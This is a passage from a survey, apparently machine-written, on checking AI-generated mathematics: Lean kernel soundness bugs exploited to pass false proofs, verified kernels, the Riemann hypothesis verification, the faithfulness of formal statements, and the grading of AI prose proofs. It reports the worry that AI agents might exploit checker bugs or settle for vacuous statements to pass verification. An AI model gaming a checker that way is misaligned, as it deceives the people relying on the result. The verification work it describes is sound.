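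nanoda did not have this bug. It had an unrelated one, which someone else had reported and its developers had fixed a week earlier. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs at once, so it passed Lean's kernel and the week-old version of nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the note that came with the repaired version, therefore advised users to update nanoda as well. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

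People found more bugs around the same time, many of them with AI. Days before the Collatz affair, Patrick Hulin had found a soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) rates it less serious, because only code already running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such code has cruder ways to cheat. Afterwards Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the kernel. nanoda would have caught a proof that exploited any of them. By late August de Moura was writing a second postmortem, about the whole bug hunt.

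A kernel also depends on the software underneath it. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that carried Lean's blue check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) traces the error to a low-level text-handling function in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on while it runs, rather than to the kernel's logic. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

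These discoveries raised the worry that an AI agent, told to prove a hard theorem, might find it easier to exploit a bug in the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls this concern theoretical. As of 3 December, Joachim Breitner had not seen an agent try it without explicit instructions, only "publicity stunts" that made it look that way. He works on Lean's kernels, so he is well placed to know, but a successful exploit would be hard to see. The Lean manual is more cautious and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

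### Paulson's objection to large kernels

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, draws a broader lesson from the Collatz affair. One of his two complaints about systems like Lean is that their kernels do too much. Set theory and simple type theory start from a few principles, and everything else, including inductive definitions and recursive functions, can be derived from them. Isabelle and its relatives derive such features outside the kernel. The work is tedious, "like breaking rocks", but a mistake in it cannot make the system unsound. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, and that is where the bug was. Rocq, whose logic is similar, has had soundness bugs in its built-in support for recursive functions.

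Paulson also objects to storing proof terms. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a programming language in which "theorem" could be a protected data type. Only the rules of inference can create an object of that type, so a program that holds one must have reached it by valid steps, and it doesn't need to store the proof. Supporters of stored proofs answer that an independent program can recheck them. Paulson replied that he knew of no case in which such a program had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had just missed one.

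De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, makes the opposing point that an attacker can pass off a bad proof by tampering with Lean's compiled files or memory, regardless of what the elaborator would have allowed. To guard against this, a separate program running in its own process can check the proof term from scratch. Rechecking still worked in July in the sense that the attack needed two distinct bugs in two programs, one of which was out of date. Lean (2026) had argued more generally in a June presentation that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

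The further bugs that Selsam found support de Moura's position, because nanoda did catch those, although nobody had yet used them to get a false theorem accepted. Paulson seems to have the better argument about the size of the kernel, and Lean's developers have acted on a version of it. They are now simplifying the logic so that checkers are easier to write. Breitner thinks people exaggerated the doubts about the theory of nested inductive types, but grants that the code for them involves "hairy bookkeeping". In August he released a tool that does much the same work that Paulson recommends, constructing any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proving that the result obeys the expected rules.

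Paulson advises anyone who cares mainly about soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4, which have very small kernels, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct. Lean had no kernel like Candle's in July but had two by October.

### What the verified kernels prove

A verified kernel is a proof checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of something false. Carneiro had been working towards one for years. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes the early steps, which were a checker for Lean written in Lean itself and a start on formalizing the theory needed to prove it correct. In July the checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel, because Carneiro had copied that part of the design. The proof of correctness had not reached inductive types, and finishing it would have exposed the bug.

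Breitner began looking for a quicker route on 30 July. The first attempt was a checker that used set theory to justify each of its steps, so that every accepted proof would come with its own guarantee. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Breitner then set out to prove the checker itself correct, once and for all. The result was con-leche, which Claude models wrote and verified under Breitner's close supervision.

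*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a theorem that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, along the lines of Carneiro's. In such a model, `False` is the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of it, so con-leche can't accept one. Programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof would have made the theorem impossible to prove. The guarantee does not slow checking. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

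The theorem still rests on assumptions:

- The set theory behind the model has to be consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
- The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a mistake through.
- The theorem is about con-leche's source code. The compiler that turns it into a running program, and the runtime beneath it, could still introduce errors.

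To guard against errors in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used a verification tool, Aeneas, to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to contain the same error as Lean's, so a proof that passes both programs is well protected against such errors. Lean now includes both programs, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and the command `lake check --paranoid` checks a project with all four and with two builds of the official kernel. De Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to follow within months. Breitner mentions rumours that AI has since finished the theory behind it, though nobody has published the work.

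### Four questions about a Lean proof

The Xena Project's post of 12 November 2026 sets out what to ask before believing that Lean code proves a theorem:

1. Does the formal statement match the statement in prose?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Running Lean on code shows whether it compiles. An ordinary computer can do this for a small project, but a large one may need more memory. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at the company's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it. He had also put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off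 part of the computer, because code from an AI could in theory delete his files.

A proof may also compile in one version of Lean but not in another. When Artificial Wasteland's agents checked the site's own 26 Lean files against the four questions, two no longer compiled because Lean had changed since the agents wrote them.

A submission can fail to prove the theorem as stated if it hides a `sorry`, adds extra axioms or redefines notation. A tool called comparator checks for all of these. Someone first writes the intended statement in a separate file, the "challenge", with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, which cannot run code. It then confirms that the exported theorem is the same as the one in the challenge and passes the proof to the kernel. Users can also check the exported data with other kernels to guard against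 bugs in the official one.

So programs can answer three of the four questions. They cannot tell whether a formal statement means what a paper's author meant, and the two meanings can differ over something as small as whether zero counts as a natural number. Six kernels accepted all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files, but its agents found and corrected 13 sentences on the site that claimed more than the files proved. Comparator can confirm that two formal statements agree, but it can't detect an error that both share.

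### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof consists of 175,187 files. Its five main theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. On the day of its release, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records how far the checks had got by 22:05 UTC that day.

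All the modules had compiled without errors by 16:43. The five theorems depended on the three standard axioms and no others. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files that the proof used with the official copies, byte for byte, and found no difference, which rules out a doctored library. The exported proof came to 61.6 gigabytes. The kernels gave these results:

| Kernel | Language | Result | Time |
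|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, module by module | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Rust | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Lean | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, module by module | Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | C++ | Accepted by the next day | Single thread, still running at 22:05 UTC |

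Some of these runs had problems at first. lean4lean reached its default step limit in five modules, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one of the types in it. The newest version of con-leche did support the type. By the following day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, con-ron had accepted the proof too.

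Alpöge's code used Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the bug that Trail of Bits reported. Relying on the blue check marks alone would therefore be a concern, but nanoda and con-ron also checked the proof from exported data, and both are Rust programs that do not use Lean's runtime. A false proof would have had to get past several kernels written by different authors in different languages, including two kernels that have been proved to accept nothing false.

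Dozens of other people reported that they had compiled the code and obtained exactly the same exported file. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo, which finished without errors on 21 November. Rubinstein used Claude Code as well, so the company whose model found the proof also supplied the agent that ran two of the most thorough checks. The scripts and logs are public, though, and someone who distrusts the agent can download the exported proof and run a kernel on it directly. With con-leche, this check takes about 50 gigabytes of memory and less than four minutes on 64 threads.

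Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran this shorter version through comparator and all six kernels, counting the two builds of the official kernel separately. After five hours, comparator accepted the proof.

None of this requires anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, of 22 November, is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 further claims in the language of classical number theory. It does not fully prove any of the 13, so a reader still has to go to the Lean code for those proofs.

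The statement was the one part that people had to read for themselves. Mathlib already contained it, under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. It is the claim that every complex number s at which the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the definition. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. For a conjecture whose definitions are not yet in Mathlib, somebody would first have to write a statement and have it vetted before those tools could compare a theorem with it.

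## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Number theorists and Lean experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof of it. Most theorems aren't vetted this way. The person or, often now, the AI model formalizing a result usually writes the statement and several new definitions along with the proof. No kernel can certify that the formal statement means the same as the prose one, a property researchers call faithfulness, so someone has to judge it.

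### False, vacuous and weakened statements

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that if n is at least 3, no two positive whole numbers have nth powers that add up to another nth power. Xena gives an attempt at stating it in Lean, which in slightly different notation is:

```lean
def FermatMisstated : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

This statement is false, although it looks right. Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and the two sides are equal when x = y = z = 0 and n = 3. The statement still compiles, and the mistake would come to light only when somebody tried to prove it.

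To repair the statement, one assumes that x, y and z are all greater than 0. Suppose the writer adds those assumptions but gets the last inequality the wrong way round:

```lean
theorem fermat_vacuous (x y z n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n)
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : z < 0) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n :=
  absurd hz (Nat.not_lt_zero z)
```

No natural number is less than 0, so no values of x, y, z and n satisfy the assumptions. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. Its proof is one line long, contains no `sorry` and needs no unusual axioms, but it doesn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A simple precaution is to ask for one example that satisfies all the assumptions.

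Other errors leave a statement true and with some content, but weaker than the original. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten projects on Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI agents were trying to prove that a computer can multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. Of the five projects the platform listed as proved, three proved the full claim and two covered only fixed numerical tables. A single auditor made these judgements, so a second might classify the projects differently.

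Number types can also change what a formal statement means. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of formalizing "3/2 = 1.5". If the writer doesn't specify the type, Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers and drops the remainder, so one can end up proving that 3/2 = 1. Mickus and Petkevičius found the same error in a real project, where Lean had evaluated the exponent in 12^(1/7) as 0 and the whole expression as 1. Lean also gives every function a value for every input, so x/0 and the square root of a negative number are both 0. Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2022 analysis of 150 failed translations, in which mismatched definitions were the most common fault.

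### How much a person has to read

Anyone who knows Lean can spot the missing condition in the Fermat example, because the statement is one line long and everything in it comes from Mathlib. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, is much harder to check. Someone has submitted one to a collection of conjectures run by Google DeepMind. According to Xena, it depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which still lacks some of the necessary definitions.

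In October, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file containing the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of all 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no regular family. When the Xena post appeared in November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

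Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but belongs to a different theorem. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38, or 13 per cent, for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Xena's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished. A reader has to compare the paper with the code to notice the gap.

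### A proof as evidence for its statement

Xena considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is right. But a proof is good evidence against only some errors in a statement.

The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, so that the real group was missing from the list, that group would be a counterexample and no proof could exist. Axiom's proof therefore rules out almost any mistake that leaves a group out. But if a definition admits groups that don't belong, the theorem becomes weaker and easier to prove. In the extreme case, one entry on the list might admit every simple group, and the proof would take one line. The size of Axiom's proof makes that very unlikely, but a definition that is slightly too broad could still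 have gone unnoticed.

It also matters who wrote the statement, and when. If experts fixed it in advance, the prover could not adjust it. If one AI system writes both the statement and the proof, and revises whatever fails, it will tend to discard false statements and keep weak or vacuous ones, which are easier to prove. A successful proof is then much weaker evidence.

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a routine test. Its system, Theo, consists of AI agents that formalize research papers. Before using a new definition, Theo lists well-known facts about the concept and tries to prove them from the definition. If it can't, the definition may be wrong or too awkward to work with. Several agents write competing versions, and another agent chooses among them by the share of facts proved, a model's assessment of their faithfulness, and their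 length. The test can't expose a wrong definition if all the listed facts also hold for it.

The researchers applied Theo to seven papers, and human experts confirmed that the formalizations were faithful. Five of the seven assume theorems from earlier papers as axioms. These axioms need especially careful reading, because nobody has proved them in Lean and a misstated one may be false.

### What the Navier–Stokes code certifies

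The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A million-dollar problem set by the Clay Mathematics Institute is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI released a prose proof of more than 120 pages that this can happen, along with Lean code in its *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository. The code proves that for every positive viscosity there are a smooth initial flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. One version covers fluid that fills all of space and considers only solutions with bounded energy. Another covers flows that repeat periodically.

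In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, but conclude that it does not confirm the argument in the prose paper. They make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct. Some press coverage missed this. Amprazis (2026), in *OpenAI*, an article on a Greek technology site, reported that the discrepancies called the validity of the proof into question.

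Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. The first is to produce any Lean proof that compiles, given a correct formal statement and a supposed prose proof. The second is to translate a whole text so that every definition, lemma and argument keeps its meaning. A system that does the first task can ignore mistakes in the prose. To demonstrate this, they asked ChatGPT to translate a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors.

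Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined, with average value zero. Write N for the rate of change in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹F for the function with average zero whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be:

```
Prose paper:   size of N⁻¹F up to order m  ≤  constant × size of F up to order m + 4
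Lean code:     size of N⁻¹F up to order m  ≤  constant × size of F up to order m + 5
```

"Size up to order r" is the largest absolute value reached by the function or any of its derivatives up to the rth. The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F.

Both proofs break F into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. To recover N⁻¹F, they divide each wave's coefficient by a number that can be as small as a constant times 1/(1 + |k|), so the coefficient can grow by a factor proportional to 1 + |k|. Each extra derivative of F offsets one such factor. With four extra derivatives, the terms shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻³, and their sum is finite in two dimensions because the exponent is greater than 2. The Lean proof requires a fifth derivative because it uses an auxiliary lemma that assumes an exponent of 4. This makes its estimate weaker, but F has derivatives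 of every order, so the estimate is still enough to prove the main theorem.

In the other example, both the arguments and the results differ. The prose paper bounds a quantity involving the fluid's pressure by citing a known theorem about certain integral operators. The Lean proof uses a simpler property of those operators and compensates with another inequality. Its bound depends on how fast the velocity varies from place to place as well as on the size of the velocity. Neither bound is easy to derive from the other.

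Mickus and Petkevičius, who cite this paper, propose a rule for audits that partly addresses this. Once Lean has accepted a complete proof, an auditor needs to check the main statement and the definitions it uses, but not the statements of the helper lemmas, because even an odd-looking helper lemma cannot make a faithful main theorem false. By this rule, the fifth derivative is irrelevant to anyone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to cite Lemma 8.6 with its four derivatives, since the Lean code doesn't prove that version.

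Bastounis and colleagues are right that the prose paper still needs referees, but they go too far when they write that a correct formal proof doesn't "say anything" about the prose one. Lean has confirmed the lemmas that match. And once the theorem is known to be true, a referee can stop worrying that the argument leads to a false conclusion. The paper on Theo shows that closer translation is possible on a smaller scale. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues want a formalization to follow the original proof's strategy, and when Theo did this, it exposed a gap in a published proof. A system that was free to replace the argument might have proved the theorem another way without anyone noticing the gap.

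Even a perfect translation into Lean would have left mathematicians unhappy with the Navier–Stokes result. The official problem, written in 2000, allows an external force in two of its options, but most experts wanted to know what happens without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago agreed that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but said that "the most important problem is unsolved". Comparing the Lean statement with the official prose would not have revealed this mismatch, because the prose itself differed from what people cared about.

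### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation, which they summarize as saying that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook. Its author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a certain number of variables and picks one of them, p. The author then makes a definition and a claim:

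1. Let m be the least natural number for which the equation p(m, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
2. Let r = 1/(m + 1).
3. Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra in line 3 is trivial, but line 1 assumes that such an m exists. If the equation has a solution for every m, then r is undefined and, according to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage.

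No program can always tell which case it is in. The halting problem is Turing's question of whether a given program stops on a given input. A theorem completed in 1970 turns this into the question of whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers, and nine unknowns are enough. We can choose p so that the equation has no solution for m exactly when a particular program runs forever on input m. Line 1 then makes sense only if that program runs forever on some input.

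A device that solves the halting problem could test whether a program stops on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program stops on all of them, the search never ends. Logicians have proved that no other way of using the device would always settle the question either. Bastounis and colleagues then add more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of m. Each layer makes the question harder, in the sense that a device for the previous level can't always answer it. A translator that handled all of these passages correctly would have to solve problems at every finite level, which is precisely what "harder than any computational problem" means.

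Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't solve this problem, because Lean can accept a wrong translation by using a default value for something that doesn't exist. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − m = 0 has the solution x₁ = m, x₂ = 0 for every m, so the m in line 1 does not exist. But a model might translate "the least number such that" with Mathlib's function `sInf`, which returns 0 for an empty set. Lean would then take m to be 0 and r to be 1, and it would accept the proof.

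The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on everyday translation because it concerns a translator that must answer correctly for every polynomial and can never answer "I don't know". A practical translator could make the assumption explicit and prove that if such an m exists, the equation in line 3 holds. It could also report that the textbook never showed that m exists, as a good human referee would. Referees can't decide these questions in general either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer people to machines. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would have to leave many cases open.

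The mistranslations in the Navier–Stokes code do not involve undecidable questions. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the relevant passages and asked about discrepancies, it explained each of the two in a little over three minutes. The `sInf` example is more useful in practice than the theorem it illustrates, because default values can cause mistakes in ordinary work too.

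### The dispute over Meta's textbooks

In May 2026 Meta released ATLAS, a Lean library made from 26 open-access textbooks. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how thousands of AI agents did the translation. The library has over 45,000 declarations (definitions and theorems) in about 500,000 lines of code. Meta's announcement, *AutoformBot* (2026), calls it "verified". A Chinese summary, 科研空间's *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (2026), gives the reported success rate as 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71.3 per cent.

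Bastounis and colleagues quote three Lean users from the community's chat forum who read the code and were unimpressed. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta reported that its agents had formalized 56 per cent of the statements. McCarthy could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0 per cent. Brian Nugent looked at algebraic geometry, where the reported figure was about 60 per cent, and wrote that the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful.

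These are forum comments about a few of the 26 books, and they don't all make the same complaint. Nugent objects that the successes were not new, but they could still be accurate. Even so, borderline cases can't explain a gap between 56 per cent and zero. Meta had checked for faithfulness mainly with other AI models, which must have been far too lenient on McCarthy's book. The next steps listed in June slides from Meta (2026) include work with Lean experts on faithfulness and on preventing cheating.

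Bastounis and colleagues blame the failure on the method of guessing translations until Lean accepts one, which they consider doomed because of their theorem. A simpler explanation is what Meta's slides call "infrastructure panic", in which agents give up as soon as they find that the definitions they need are missing. That would account for Nugent's finding that the system succeeded only where Mathlib already contained what it needed.

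### Equivalence tests and judge models

If a trusted formal statement already exists, a program can compare the new one with it. The tool comparator did this for the Riemann hypothesis by checking that the two were the same. Other tests allow for differences in wording. BEq+, for example, takes a generated statement and a formal reference and tries to prove each from the other.

Such a test has to restrict the prover to routine steps. Any two theorems are logically equivalent because both are true, so a strong enough prover could show that Fermat's Last Theorem is "equivalent" to 2 + 2 = 4. But with a weak prover, the test will miss some statements that do match. The test also needs a reference statement, which a new research result usually lacks.

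The comparison is more reliable if the original is itself formal. *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) announced a translation of 1,276 theorem statements from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean, with a proof that each Lean version has the same structure as the original. The translation took about 60,000 lines of Lean and the proofs about 720,000 lines of Rocq.

When the original statement is in prose, developers mostly rely on language models as judges. One technique is back-translation, in which a model translates the Lean statement into ordinary English without seeing the original, then compares the two English versions. Theo combines this with direct comparison. It first strips comments from the code, since a comment such as "this is Fermat's Last Theorem" could mislead the judge. Two different models each make a blind and a direct comparison, and another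 agent decides whether any discrepancy they report is real. One confirmed discrepancy is enough to reject the statement. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody still has to check the back-translation. If the code resembles a famous theorem, a model might well describe that theorem instead of the one in the code.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate judge models are. For each definition and theorem in a paper, its tool, LeanTrail, retrieves 20 candidates from the Lean code and asks a model whether any is equivalent. A separate program checks whether the proof is complete, and the model never sees the result, so a bad judgement can't cause an unproved theorem to be counted as proved. Two people who knew Lean had agreed on the right answers for 98 items from three projects.

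| Measure | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Items given the correct status | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| "Formalized" verdicts that were wrong | 17.9% | 0% |
| Fully formalized items that the model recognized | 85.7% | 52.4% |

The figures in the top row are inflated because about half of the 98 items had no match in either the Lean code or the project's written plan, and the tool almost never got those wrong. Only seven items were fully formalized, so the other two rows depend on very few cases. Gemini's 17.9 per cent comes to about four wrong verdicts over three runs. The test does show that the models err in opposite directions. Gemini sometimes approved a weakened statement, while GPT-6 Sol rejected faithful ones over details that the annotators considered immaterial, such as a rounded threshold. For an audit, GPT-6 Sol's errors are much safer, though they leave more for people to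 check.

One statement in the test set is weaker than the theorem it formalizes only because its symbols are in a slightly different order. The paper's theorem limits the size of sets of whole numbers that contain no three evenly spaced members, using a constant c that must be the same for all such sets. The Lean version introduces c after the set, so c may depend on the set. For almost any particular set, one can choose a c that makes the bound true, so the Lean version has very little content.

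### Reducing what people must read

Yanahama and Sannai instead leave the judgement to people but reduce the code they have to read. Their algorithm, Lean Compass, starts from a theorem's statement and collects the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on. It ignores anything that appears only inside the proof of a theorem, because the kernel has already checked that. It keeps everything inside a definition, because a change there could alter the theorem's meaning, and it always keeps axioms.

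They tried it on six Lean projects, counting the definitions and theorems that each main result depends on before and after:

| Project | Average reduction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | Over 99% | 309 items to 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 96.2% | 1,963 to 5 |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 227 to 14 |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 69.0% | 196 to 94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (six milestones) | 59.8% | 23 to 16 |
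| XMSS (cryptography) | 27.3% | 9 to 8 |

The method works best where long proofs lead to statements in familiar terms. In the prime number theorem project, most of the main theorems use only concepts from Mathlib, which Yanahama and Sannai treat as trustworthy, so for those the reader only has to check the statement. In the cryptography project, most of the code consists of definitions, and nearly all of it can affect what the theorems mean. The percentages are based on the number of items, not the time needed to check them, and one difficult definition may take longer than a dozen easy ones.

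At the largest scale, the classification of finite simple groups still leaves a reader 5,600 lines of essential definitions to check, only about 2 per cent of the code that the file imports. To check them, the reader has to know both Lean and the construction of the sporadic groups, and few people do.

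## Checking proofs written in ordinary language

More than half of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came without Lean code, so the only way to check them was to read them. The same is true of most papers in mathematics journals. Even when Lean code exists, it may prove the theorem differently from the paper, as it did for the Navier–Stokes equations, so a reader, increasingly a language model, still has to check the paper's own argument.

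### What a reader has to judge

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists the claim until compelled to accept it. The writer of a paper has to guess which steps the sceptic will object to, and leaves out the other steps.

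A reader also has to decide which cited results to trust. *Equivariant homomorphisms and Mordell--Weil groups of twists of Albanese varieties* (2026) gives a counterexample to a theorem in an earlier paper. The example also contradicts the corrected version of the theorem, which had already been published. A proof that relied on either version could reach a false conclusion even if every other step was correct.

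Sometimes it is unclear what a proof was supposed to show. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge looked for errors in AI-written proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. Two people with mathematical training reviewed the 29 errors it reported and upheld 26. In the other three cases, the AI had proved exactly what the statement asked for, but the judge compared its proof with a longer one in Thomas Heath's edition that also covers cubes, and marked their omission as an error.

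Even a plain mistake may be hard to find when it is in one line of a long proof. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language model's proof that required writing X² + 7 as a sum of four squares of polynomials. The model chose the polynomials X² + 2, −1, −1 and −1. At X = 1, X² + 7 equals 8, but the sum of the squares is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. Anyone can check this line in seconds once someone points it out, so the difficulty is in deciding which line to test.

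Readers who do find a fault may disagree about what it is. In September 2026 a paper claimed to prove that Catalan's constant (1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …, about 0.916) is irrational. A commenter on Hacker News noticed an inconsistency in one of its formulas. Someone else reported on the forum MathOverflow that an AI-assisted check could repair one theorem, but that a later coefficient came out near +0.8 instead of −0.00966. *A note on a recent claimed proof of the irrationality* (2026) found the same sign in the larger cases, but it also found a mistake in the MathOverflow check, whose code had cut off an infinite series after 21 terms.

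### How mathematicians grade AI proofs

School competitions are the easiest setting for grading prose proofs, since the problems have known solutions and the proofs are short. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. The IMO officially certified Google's result, while former medallists graded OpenAI's (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*).

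First Proof is the closest thing to an exam for research mathematics. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas, or minor theorems, from their own unpublished work, and kept their proofs encrypted until 14 February. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the organizers' own tests, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only those of the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. Most of the outside submissions looked like "very convincing nonsense", and experts began to question several that had at first seemed credible.

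OpenAI's submission shows how unstable the verdicts were. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, initially said that six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, the company said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five did, and that it was no longer confident in its proof of problem 2. Its staff had also helped the model a little by suggesting that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful, asking it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and sometimes picking the best of several attempts. Six proofs by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia were each accepted by a majority of the assessors.

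The organizers did not formally grade this first batch. One of them, Lauren Williams of Harvard, later estimated that AI had solved "somewhere around six to eight" of the problems (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). For the second batch, in June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade proofs from four AI systems. Seven of the ten problems had at least one correct solution. Some solutions were flawless and others needed minor revisions. In one case the referees admired a strategy that differed from the human one. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who contributed a problem to the first batch, told Johnson that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right".

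That effort would have been greater if the problems had been open. Somebody had already solved every First Proof problem, so the referees knew that each claim was true and had one proof of it to compare with.

### How DeepSeek trained a grader

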